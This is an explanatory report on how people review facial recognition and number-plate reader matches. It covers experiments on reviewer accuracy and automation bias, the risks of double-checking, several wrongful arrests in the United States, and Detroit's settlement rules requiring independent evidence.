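In a face search, it is hard to hide the software's answer from reviewers until they have made a judgement, because the list of candidates they must review is already an answer from the software. Trained examiners compare each candidate with the probe image feature by feature (ears, scars, hairline, nose shape) and consider whether age, lighting or camera angle could explain each difference.

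People easily recognise faces they know, even in poor pictures, but find strangers' faces much harder. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports that the average person gets 10% to 30% of answers wrong in standard tests that ask whether two photographs show the same stranger. Professionals are not necessarily better. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs.

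The software makes the reviewer's task even harder because its wrong candidates are usually look-alikes. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) measured how accurately people review candidate lists in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. For each applicant, Cognitec's software picked the eight most similar faces from more than a million Australian passport photographs. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with an earlier photograph of the applicant, often many years old. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or say that none of the eight faces matched.

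| Group | People | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport staff who check such lists in their daily work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |

Someone who answered "none of these" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport officers, but would never have caught a fraud. Individual officers scored from 20% to 85%, and their length of service made no difference.

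The examiners overlooked the applicant about as often as everyone else, but they picked the wrong face much less often. Avoiding wrong picks is the more useful skill when approving a match, because a wrong pick can put a stranger under suspicion. There were only seven examiners, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, and White and colleagues could not tell whether it came from training or natural ability.

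The software in that experiment is now old, and current products find the right person far more often. The findings about human reviewers are probably less outdated. Better software also finds strangers who look more like the probe image, so reviewers today may see closer look-alikes than those passport officers did.

### People and software on the same faces

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested people and software on the same 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The 184 people included 57 forensic examiners, 13 super-recognisers (people who are naturally exceptional at recognising faces) and 31 students. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person.

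The researchers scored the ratings by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a participant rates a randomly chosen same-person pair higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The median examiner scored 0.93, the median super-recogniser 0.83 and the median student 0.68. The examiners had three months and their usual tools, while the students did the test in one session, so part of the gap between them reflects working conditions.

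The best of four algorithms scored 0.96, above the median examiner. When the researchers averaged an examiner's rating with that algorithm's score, the median result was a perfect 1.0, better than averaging the ratings of two examiners. This improvement shows that the examiners and the algorithm made partly different mistakes. The algorithms date from 2015 to 2017, so the results do not show how far ahead software is now.

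### What the software's answer does to the reviewer

Averaging keeps the two judgements separate, but most reviewers see the software's answer while they are deciding. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how seeing an earlier answer affects judgement. They asked 376 volunteers to judge 12 difficult pairs of faces in a paper booklet. Some booklets had no labels. In the others, each pair had a label giving an earlier judgement of "same" or "different" person, attributed to a computer or another person. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

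| Label on the pair | Called two different people the same | Recognised that both photographs showed one person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before they called two faces a match, but did not make them measurably worse at telling faces apart. Like the software, a reviewer has a threshold for calling a match, and seeing a proposed match lowers it.

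Volunteers rejected 81% of the false matches when they had no label and 75% when the label said "same person". This drop is smaller than the literature on automation bias might suggest, and the similarity of the faces probably causes more errors than the label does. But the volunteers had unlimited time and no experience of the labels being right. In Fysh and Bindemann (2018), *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, people followed labels even after being told to ignore them. They accepted more wrong labels when they had first completed a round in which every label was correct. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's answer influenced people more when masks hid part of the faces.

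More recent experiments have used simulated systems with realistic accuracy. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants judged whether the faces matched, saw the system's answer once the faces had disappeared, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. It was wrong on the pairs that a real algorithm had scored closest to its threshold for a match.

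Participants switched to the system's answer 1,651 times. In 1,513 cases this corrected a mistake, and in 138 it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, so deferring did them good overall. But on the pairs that the system got wrong, the published figures imply that they ended up right only about a quarter of the time. (Half of these errors were false matches and half were missed ones, so this is not quite a catch rate.)

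Whether people switched answers seems to have depended on how sure they were, not on whether the system was right. When they had been guessing, they switched on 30% of the pairs the system got right and 33% of those it got wrong. When they had been certain, they switched on 6.7% of each.

Participants would have scored 92.3% by copying the system every time. The 160 participants in the experiment by Carragher and colleagues also did worse than they would have by copying the system. They scored 82.2% alone and 91.3% with the system, which was right 95% of the time. The faces stayed on the screen in this experiment, and a few participants got everything right. Before they started, only 12 of the 160 expected to do better than the system would alone.

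In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), no participant scored 100%, even though the system made no mistakes and participants knew it was over 99.9% accurate on similar tests.

Telling people how accurate the system is may not help much either. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) described one system to each participant in three ways, as 95% accurate, 70% accurate and of unknown accuracy. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the descriptions.

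### When a veto lowers accuracy

Some researchers conclude from these results that the human limits the team's accuracy. That is true of the tasks they tested, but it depends on how often the software is right. A reviewer who can reject the software's proposals improves accuracy only by rejecting more wrong proposals than right ones. If the software is nearly always right, even a careful reviewer can fail to do this.

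Suppose a reviewer rejects 70% of wrong proposals and mistakenly rejects 10% of right ones. The table applies these invented rates to 1,000 proposals from a very accurate system and to the 1,000 database searches in the previous section. In those searches, the software always returned somebody, although only 600 of the people sought were on file.

| | Right before review | Right decisions after review | Wrong matches approved |
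|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system | 950 | 890 | 15 instead of 50 |
| Database search with no threshold | 599 | 820 | 120 instead of 401 |

With the accurate system, the reviewer stops 35 wrong matches but also 95 right ones, so accuracy falls from 95% to 89%. To keep accuracy at 95% while stopping the same share of wrong matches, the reviewer would have to reject fewer than 3.7% of the right ones. In the database search, the same reviewer raises accuracy from 60% to 82%.

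The argument for removing the human is therefore much weaker for police searches than for passport gates. Even for passport gates it is incomplete, because it relies on overall accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake equally. Stopping a genuine traveller delays them by a few minutes, but an officer who lets an impostor through may not get another chance to catch them. A police force could reasonably accept the fall in overall accuracy from 95% to 89% if it meant approving 15 wrong matches instead of 50.

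A veto is also safer than a general power to overrule, because a reviewer who can only reject proposed matches cannot add false ones. In most of these experiments, people could overrule the system in both directions, so they could create new false matches by changing its "different" to "same".

The 70% catch rate may be too high, however. Reviewers who found the right answer on only half of White's lists would probably reject fewer than 70% of the look-alikes that a database search produces.

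### Designing the comparison

Making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the software's is a sensible precaution, but the experiment by Hua and colleagues suggests that it does little if they can then change their minds. Participants answered before every piece of advice and still abandoned correct answers. It would be safer to keep the first answer on record and send any disagreement with the software to somebody else. In a candidate-list search, reviewers can also write down the distinctive features of the probe image before they open the list. This stops them from reading the first candidate's features into a blurred photograph.

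Hiding each candidate's rank has almost no downside. In *The Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Itiel Dror and colleagues (2012) gave 23 fingerprint examiners lists of candidates from a computer search and secretly moved the matching print up or down. Examiners were more likely to miss the match when it was low on the list, and their false identifications tended to involve prints near the top. There is no obvious reason why face reviewers would be immune to this effect. The passport lists in White's experiment were in random order, so rank cannot explain the poor scores there.

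Researchers disagree about whether to hide the similarity score. Mueller and colleagues recommend showing it. In their test, only 10% of the pairs showed two different people. Participants who saw just "match" or "mismatch" became more willing to say "match", and they shifted towards the system's answer as much on borderline pairs as on clear ones. Those who saw a score were more cautious on borderline pairs, but both groups were equally good overall at telling matches from mismatches. The system never made a mistake, so the experiment could not show whether seeing the score helps people catch errors.

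Kokje and colleagues tested advice that was sometimes wrong. Showing participants the score as well as the answer improved overall accuracy by 1.13%, but only because they followed correct advice more often. The score did not help when the advice was wrong, and participants were 29.2% less accurate in those cases with or without it. Only a few pairs came with wrong advice, so this finding is not conclusive. On this evidence, a force that wants its reviewers to catch false matches has little reason to show them the score before they decide.

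A shorter list gives the reviewer fewer chances to pick the wrong person, but it may leave out the right one. If a reviewer has a 5% chance of accepting any one look-alike, and these chances are independent, the risk of accepting somebody wrong is about 10% with two candidates, 34% with eight and 92% with 50. The real increase would be less steep, since candidates lower down the list usually look less like the probe image. A long list was worth the risk when software ranked the right person first only some of the time. Good software now nearly always does so if the photograph is clear, so a long list mostly adds wrong candidates. A long list is still worth the risk when the photograph is poor.

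Organisations can also choose reviewers by testing them. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) reports that super-recognisers scored 76% on White's candidate-list test, examiners 69% and students 46%. Experience is a poor substitute for a test because it did not predict accuracy in either study of passport staff.

But the gains may be smaller than these averages suggest. Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, gave students standard face tests and then had them check passport candidate lists. Choosing the students who had done best on the standard tests improved accuracy on the lists by only about 7%, so it is better to test applicants on the job they will do. Combining several people's answers helped more than choosing the top scorers. Super-recognisers may also need monitoring for overconfidence. In Hahn, Tang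 and colleagues (2022), *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, the super-recognisers' ratings clustered at the confident ends of the scale, while the examiners used the whole scale and agreed with each other more.

### Averaging a person's rating with the software's score

If accuracy were the only aim, averaging independent judgements would be the best of these designs. In Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), *Unlocking the power of partnership*, the reviewer rates each pair without seeing the software's score. A formula then stretches or shrinks the software's scores to fit the reviewer's scale:

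rescaled score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score) × (highest rating − lowest rating) + lowest rating

Suppose reviewers rate each pair of faces from 1 (sure they are different people) to 5 (sure they are the same), and the software scores it from 0 to 1. A software score of 0.75 converts to 4 on the reviewers' scale (0.75 × 4 + 1). If the reviewer rated the pair 2, the average is 3, which is undecided. Under a simple veto, the reviewer would have rejected this match, while a reviewer who deferred to the software would have approved it.

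Phillips and colleagues applied the method to 73 people who had rated 84 pairs of faces. The software alone had an AUC of 0.947. Averaging its ratings with each person's gave a mean AUC of 0.962, but about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the software alone, and the worst scored 0.874. Whether averaging helped depended mainly on how close the person's accuracy was to the software's. People whose AUC was up to 0.092 lower than the software's improved the result, while most people further below made it worse. When the researchers combined the software only with people within that range and used the software alone in place of the others, the mean rose to 0.969.

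The cut-off of 0.092 was chosen because it worked best on those same 73 people, so it would probably do slightly less well on new ones. On the 20 pairs from the 2018 test, the best cut-off was 0.188. The two results came from different software, one from 2015 and the other from 2017. An organisation that wanted to use this method would have to measure its own staff against its own software, then tell some reviewers that their judgement no longer counted.

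The method is also less suited to candidate lists than to separate pairs. Everyone on a list is there because the software gave them a high score, so the score is less useful for telling which of them, if any, is the right person. Averaging can also lead to approval of a match that the reviewer doubted. If a named person has to accept responsibility for the identification, an organisation could require the reviewer's approval and use the average as an additional test.

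### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 30% of the false matches they see, and that a match goes forward only if both approve it. Of 100 false matches, the first reviewer approves 30. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the second approves nine of those 30.

The two reviewers' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same look-alikes deceive most people. Suppose that half of the false matches are easy, and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard, and each reviewer misses 50%. Each reviewer still misses 30% on average, but both miss 1% of the easy matches and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% of all false matches.

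If the second reviewer can see that the first has approved a match, and accepts 90% of the first reviewer's mistakes, 27 mistakes get through.

| Arrangement | False matches approved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30 |
| Two, with independent errors | 9 |
| Two, judging separately, when half of the matches are hard | 13 |
| Two, when the second sees the first's approval and usually agrees | 27 |

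The last arrangement takes nearly twice as much staff time as one reviewer and catches three more false matches. It also puts two names on each of the 27 mistakes, which makes them look better supported. The EU AI Act's two-person requirement would allow this arrangement.

Requiring approval from a second reviewer who works separately can also cause more true matches to be rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, the share rejected rises from 10% to as much as 19%.

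The 90% figure is invented, and no experiment has measured how often police face reviewers go along with mistakes. The nearest evidence comes from Howard and colleagues, whose volunteers trusted other people's judgement slightly less than a computer's but were swayed about as much by it. Labelling a pair of faces "same person" rather than "different people" raised false matches by 8.3 percentage points when the label came from a human and 8.7 points when it came from a computer. Both effects are much smaller than going along with 90% of mistakes. But the volunteers did not know the person whose judgement they saw, and at work that person might be a senior colleague.

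Hospitals provide better evidence on how double-checking works in practice. For *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (2021), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses in an Australian children's hospital give 5,140 doses of medicine. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these, and one nearly always did, but only 36 of the checks were independent. In almost all the others, the second nurse already knew what the first had concluded. Among the doses that required a double-check, the error rate was not significantly lower for those that got one.

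In 2004, the FBI ran a computer search for a fingerprint found on a bag of detonators after the Madrid train bombings. The search returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. One examiner declared that the print was Mayfield's, and two colleagues and a court-appointed expert confirmed it. The print belonged to an Algerian man. In a 2006 review, the Justice Department's inspector general attributed the error partly to the unusual similarity of the two prints, which is more likely when searching a huge database. The inspector general also cited the verifiers' knowledge that a colleague had already made the identification.

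Even when two reviewers judge separately, the value of combining their ratings depends on who is paired. When Phillips and colleagues averaged the ratings of people paired at random, the mean AUC was 0.946 in one test and 0.874 in the other, no better than the old software alone. Choosing the pairs to get the best results raised these figures to 0.973 and 0.961. A force that wants a second opinion therefore needs to know how accurate both reviewers are and to keep them from seeing each other's answers.

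### Live facial recognition

An examiner in a laboratory may have weeks to compare two faces, but an officer using live facial recognition has to compare them while the person is walking away. At 1.4 metres a second, a person walks 20 metres in about 14 seconds, which is less than the 18 seconds White's participants had to check a list. However, the officer has only one candidate to consider, and the watchlist photograph is often of custody standard.

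Two people usually review a proposed match. An operator, often in a van beside the cameras, compares the camera image with the watchlist photograph and judges whether the faces match. An officer on the street then decides whether to stop the person. This officer can see the person's face directly, ask their name and check identity documents, but has already heard about the match from a colleague or a handheld device. A second reviewer adds least when told of the match before making their own check.

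Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials. In their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), they traced what happened to the 42 matches. Operators rejected 16 as not credible. Officers set out to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 had been wrongly matched.

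The human check caught at most 53% of the false matches whose outcome is known (16 of 30, if all 16 rejected matches were false). Fussey and Murray found a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone rather than as a suggestion to assess. Officers on the street sometimes acted before the control room had decided.

By its own count, the Metropolitan Police had about 2,000 alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, and it classed only ten as false. In the recent Essex deployments, officers acted on 83% of alerts, compared with 62% in the London trials.

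If these figures are right, the presumption to intervene is no longer obviously a fault. With ten false alerts in 2,000, an officer who stopped everyone the system flagged would stop the wrong person about once in 200 stops. A reviewer who rejected just 1% of the true alerts would reject about 20 wanted people to avoid at most ten mistaken stops. However, the figures come from the forces themselves, whereas Fussey and Murray counted a match as correct only when an identity check had confirmed it.

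Such a low rate also means that many officers will never have seen the system make a mistake. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a youth group volunteer, after a false alert. He told the BBC that they held him for about 20 minutes, asked for his fingerprints, threatened to arrest him, and let him go after he showed them a copy of his passport. The officer on the street can correct a false alert that the operator missed, but only if willing to believe the person's documents over the match.

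## Cross-checking persons and vehicles against other sources

Shaun Thompson's passport could correct the camera's mistake because whatever made his face resemble somebody on the watchlist had no effect on the name in the passport. A second source is useful if it can be right when the first is wrong, so their errors must not share a cause.

A phone record meets this condition, unlike a second look at the same photograph. A witness who picks the suspect out of a photo line-up partly meets it, and in most of the known wrongful arrests the main question is how much evidence that witness adds.

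### Working out what a second source adds

The earlier odds calculation for live face alerts was one use of Bayes' rule, which applies to any piece of evidence:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the person is guilty ÷ chance of the evidence if the person is innocent)

The evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio in brackets. For a second piece of evidence, both chances in the ratio must take the first into account. If the second piece is a witness's identification, one of these is the chance that the witness would pick this man if he were innocent and the software had already selected him for his resemblance to the culprit.

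All the factors below are illustrative. Suppose the odds that a particular man is the culprit start at 1 to 10,000, and a face match multiplies them by 1,000. The last two rows show alternative next steps for the detective.

| Evidence | Factor | Odds of guilt | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Face match | 1,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Face match, then an independent source such as a phone record | 100 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
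| Face match, then a witness who picks him from a line-up | 2 | 1 to 5 | 17% |

The witness's factor is low because software chose the man for his likeness to the culprit. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 80% of the time. An innocent man named in an anonymous tip would resemble the culprit only by chance, so the witness might pick him 8% of the time, and an identification would multiply the odds of guilt by 10. If software instead chose him from millions of people for his likeness, the witness might pick him 40% of the time, and the factor would fall to 2.

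The other photographs in the lineup can make this worse. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest, points out that police choose these "fillers" to look like the suspect, not the culprit. The suspect is then likely to look more like the culprit than any of the fillers do.

Evidence can also lower the odds. If a time card showing that the man was at work in another state has a factor of 1/100, it lowers the odds after the face match from 1:10 to 1:1,000. Detectives who look only for evidence that supports the match will not find the time card.

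### Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. An employee of the shop's security contractor watched the camera footage and sent a copy to the police. In March 2019 an examiner at the Michigan State Police used a still from the video to search a database of licence and custody photographs. The search returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, and the examiner passed on his name. At this point the only evidence against Williams was that his face resembled the one in a poor image.

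That July, police showed six photographs to the contractor's employee, who picked Williams. She had not been in the shop during the theft and knew the thief only from the video. She and the software therefore relied on the same footage, and if the thief looked like Williams in it, both would make the same mistake. Her identification multiplied the odds that Williams was the thief by little more than 1, but the case now had a witness as well as the software's lead.

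Officers arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. He later realised that he had been driving home from work at the time of the theft and had posted a video on Instagram. Checking that post could have exposed the error before the arrest, because it did not depend on anyone's judgement of his face. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the city had no policy on face recognition at the time.

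### Porcha Woodruff

In January 2023 a man told Detroit police that he had spent part of an evening with a woman, and that a man had then robbed him at gunpoint and taken his car. A woman later returned the victim's phone to a petrol station, where a camera filmed her. A detective asked for a face search using the footage, and the search returned a 2015 custody photograph of Porcha Woodruff. The victim picked that photograph from a line-up of six.

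This identification was better than the one in the Williams case, because the victim remembered the woman from meeting her. However, the software had chosen Woodruff because she resembled the woman in the footage. If that was the woman he had met, Woodruff was likely to look familiar to him even if she was innocent. The photograph was also eight years old.

Woodruff was eight months pregnant when officers came to arrest her in February, and the victim had not described a pregnant woman. A visit to her home before the warrant would have revealed the discrepancy without relying on the photograph. Police held her for about 11 hours, and prosecutors dropped the case the following month. That August the police chief, James White, announced that officers would need other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime, CBS News reported.

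### How one match comes to look like several

In both Detroit cases the detective knew that the name had come from a face search, but this information can get lost when people pass the name on. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describe how a bank investigator looking into frauds in three Maryland counties sent a suspect's picture to a national email list. Somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in the first county that the identification came from facial recognition software. The other two counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was already a suspect in the first county.

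Police in the second and third counties thus seemed to have another force's suspicion to support their own, but there was only one match, made by an unknown person using unknown software. Officers in Maryland also compared the pictures and thought the two women looked alike. Williams spent six months in jail. The frauds had taken place while she was in Oklahoma, and her social media posts from the time carried location tags.

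The error reappeared in the warrant application in Robert Dillon's case in Florida. According to his complaint, a sheriff's sergeant told an officer investigating an attempt to lure a child from a McDonald's that photos of the suspect had "revealed a 93% match" to Dillon. The restaurant's manager then picked Dillon from a line-up. The officer wrote that Dillon was "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology", which encouraged the judge to count the match and the line-up pick as two identifications. The complaint alleges that the officer left out that the manager had described the suspect as a regular customer and that Dillon lived more than 300 miles away.

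A detective can also influence a witness's identification. The Washington Examiner's *Police relied on AI recognition software in 8 criminal arrests* reports that St. Louis police searched with a blurry image of a man in a hood and surgical mask. The software returned several custody photographs, including one of Christopher Gatlin. The victim, a security guard, had suffered brain damage in the attack. Techdirt's *Cops Are Still Bypassing Facial Recognition Controls To Build Cases Based On* reports that the lead detective later conceded in court that he had steered the witness improperly. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail.

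Two police forces in North Dakota treated the same facial recognition match to Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, differently. Fargo police appear to have checked it only against her social media accounts and driving licence photograph, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. These were more pictures of the same face, whereas bank records her lawyer later obtained showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. According to her lawsuit, as described in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in*, police in neighbouring West Fargo reviewed the match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Fargo police obtained a warrant, and Lipps spent more than five months in jail.

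### Why the counts differ

In January 2025, the Washington Post knew of eight wrongful arrests in the United States. Yu and Wessler listed 14 in April 2026, and the ACLU counted 15 in June 2026 (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition*). The latest figure, from September 2026, is "at least 16", which Attack of the Fanboy attributes to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project at New York University's law school.

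These lists differ in whom they include as well as in length. The Post included Jason Vernau of Miami, whom Yu and Wessler leave out. He had been in the bank on his own business, so the software had probably matched the right person, and the police were wrong about what he had done there. Yu and Wessler include Jason Killinger, but the match in his case came from a casino in Reno (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*). The Dillon complaint also gives a total of 15, but does not name Killinger among its examples. It describes Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale. A court convicted Lynch, but he maintains that the match was false, so counting him means accepting his account over the verdict.

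Cases also come to light late. Police arrested both Gatlin and Kimberlee Williams in 2021, but the public learned of Gatlin's case in 2025 and of Williams's in 2026. The ACLU's April list omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested over a bad cheque in 2024. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* reports that many defendants never learn that a face search led police to them, and that the Post obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations using the technology. Lists of known cases may also miss innocent people who plead guilty.

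The count is therefore a minimum. It cannot be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests have followed a face search.

### What the Washington Post found

The same January 2025 Post investigation also examined how police handled matches in general. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* reports that the Post identified 75 departments that used facial recognition, 40 of which shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records of 17 were too thin to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most had broken their own rules by doing so, according to the Post's text in the AI Incident Database.

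A department counted among the 15 if some of its arrests lacked evidence, so 15 out of 23 is a share of departments, not of arrests. The 23 departments were not a random sample, though departments that keep detailed records and give them to reporters are unlikely to be the most careless.

Biometric Update concludes that the police are to blame and that the software, if anything, works too well. It cites Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies mistaken eyewitnesses, on why victims are likely to pick a look-alike that software has found. This is right about the line-ups, but it is also a reason to consider the software and the procedure together, because a department that buys software that is very good at finding look-alikes and keeps its old line-up rules makes its line-ups less reliable.

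The usual instruction to detectives, that a match is only a lead, does not specify what would turn the lead into evidence. In a letter about the Maryland State Police's policy, the ACLU of Maryland argues that such warnings have long been standard and do not prevent wrongful arrests. It wants the policy to state that a line-up held after a face search is not independent evidence.

A court ruling in the Osorio case leaves the same gap. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's suit and held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to shield the detective from liability. But a detective who has held a line-up will say that the match was corroborated.

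### The Detroit rules

Detroit's police have had to follow more exact rules since they settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. The agreement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), and the court can enforce it for four years. The city did not admit liability. The rules cover a case from the search request to the arrest.

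A detective must have had training to request a search, and may request one only for a serious violent crime or a first-degree home invasion. An examiner records the quality of the probe image and rejects the image if it is unsuitable. If the search produces a lead, a second examiner and a supervisor must also approve it.

The report that goes to the detective shows the probe image before and after any enhancement and lists the image's defects. It states that any match will be false if the culprit has no photograph in the database. It also gives the date of the matching photograph and the number of other photographs of the same person on file. If the database holds five other pictures of a man and the search returned none of them, the one that matched may have done so because of an odd angle or expression.

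Before the detective can go from this report to a line-up, a supervisor must make sure that there is an independent basis, supported by reliable evidence, for believing that the suspect committed the crime. The line-up must not include the photograph that the search produced. Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view the line-up, which would have excluded the witness against Williams. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time, and the witness records how confident they are. Nobody may tell the witness about the face search.

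To make an arrest, the detective needs independent evidence beyond both a match and a positive line-up. A form lists the likely kinds, including DNA, fingerprints, phone records and witness statements. Two commanders must approve the arrest in writing. The lead report goes to the prosecutor and accompanies any warrant request, so a judge can see where the name came from.

The requirement for evidence before the line-up provides most of the protection against misidentification. In the illustrative figures, a phone record multiplies the odds that the suspect is the culprit by 100, bringing them to 10 to 1 before the witness sees a photograph. The line-up then raises them to 20 to 1. Banning the matched photograph helps much less by itself, because another picture of the same man will usually also look like the culprit. The extra signatures on the lead also add little, since each examiner compares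 the same two faces.

"Witness statements" is the weakest item on the form. A statement that the robber drove the suspect's unusual car is independent of the suspect's face, but a busy commander might also accept a statement that the suspect looks like the robber, which only repeats the line-up's comparison of faces.

The settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed face searches between 2017 and August 2023. If auditors found a case that rested on a match alone, or on a match and a line-up, the department had to notify the prosecutor. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls the old practice a "rigged lineup" and notes that the audit could help people the police had already charged.

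### What the police reply

Police forces answer that they already treat matches as leads. T.K. Waters, the sheriff of Jacksonville, whose office ran the search in the Dillon case, said he would probably throw a detective out of his office for offering a face match as probable cause. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) quotes him in an account of another arrest by the same office, that of Jalil Richardson. Software had flagged Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, as an 85% match for a man who sold a stolen car. A witness and the witness's brother then viewed a photo line-up. Richardson spent 86 days in custody, although his time cards showed he had been at work.

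Besides the face recognition match, the only investigative step that Reason could identify was the line-up, and Richardson was in it because of the match. The sheriff's office said that face recognition was "just one tool in a large toolbox" and that it was wrong to assume face recognition had decided the matter.

The police make a better argument when they cite the results of searches. James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, wrote in 2019 that detectives had requested 7,024 searches in 2018, which produced 1,851 possible matches and 998 arrests. He did not say how many of the arrests were of the right person. Still, a search that raises the odds that a person is the culprit from 1:10,000 to 1:10 gives detectives a name worth investigating where they had none.

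Searches can also help clear people. Andrew Conlyn was charged with vehicular homicide in Florida after a crash in which he said he had been the passenger. His lawyers used Clearview AI's software to identify a passer-by whom a police body camera had filmed at the scene. The man confirmed that he had pulled Conlyn from the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the charge. The software supplied a name here too, but the evidence was the man's memory, which did not depend on the match.

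Sometimes the only evidence is a short video and a frightened witness, and a rule like Detroit's, which requires independent evidence, will then protect some guilty people. The number is unknown because nobody has published figures on correct matches that police dropped for lack of corroboration. The rule does the least harm where records of a suspect's movements are easy to get, as they were for Lipps and Richardson.

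### Number-plate readers

A number-plate reader photographs passing vehicles, converts each plate into text and compares the text with a watchlist of stolen or wanted vehicles, often called a hot list. It can raise a false alert if it misreads a character, if a vehicle from another state has the same number as a listed one, or if the list is out of date, and each of these faults needs a different check.

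| Fault | A check that can catch it | A check that repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread character | An officer reads the plate on the car | A dispatcher looks up the number that the camera produced |
| Same number, but another state or type of vehicle | An officer compares the state, make, model and colour with the record | An officer reads only the letters and digits |
| Out-of-date record | A call to the force that entered the record | A second look at the same record |

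In San Francisco in March 2009, a plate reader on a police car misread a 3 as a 7 on Denise Green's Lexus. It was dark and the picture was blurred. The officers radioed the misread number, and a dispatcher correctly confirmed that it was on the wanted list, but it belonged to a grey GMC truck. A sergeant then followed Green and waited behind her at a traffic light without reading her plate. Officers ordered her out of the car at gunpoint and handcuffed her. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a jury could find the stop unreasonable because nobody had checked the plate by eye.

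In August 2020 police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam and four girls aged six to 17. The officers drew their guns, made the girls lie face down in a car park and handcuffed some of them. The plate reader had read Gilliam's plate correctly, but the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana with the same number. The officers would have caught the mistake by checking the vehicle type on the record, but not by rereading the plate. The city agreed in 2024 to pay $1.9 million.

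Out-of-date records are harder to catch from the roadside. In 2018 deputies in California held Brian Hofer, a privacy campaigner, and his brother at gunpoint in a hired car that police had already recovered after an earlier theft. The car's plate and make matched the record, which still listed it as stolen. The FBI's rules for its national database require officers to confirm a hit with the agency that entered the record before they seize the vehicle, but police often stop the car first. A criminal who copies the plate of another car of the same model can defeat all of these checks for a while. In military targeting, too, several checks can rely on the same out-of-date record, as in the strike on a school at Minab in Iran, which the next section covers.

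Few forces publish error rates for their plate readers. Jason Potts, a police officer in Vallejo, California, ran a randomised trial of the city's readers and reported in 2018 that 37% of the hits from fixed cameras were misreads. As with live face recognition, a camera can read nearly every plate correctly and still produce this high a share of false hits, because so few passing vehicles are on the list.

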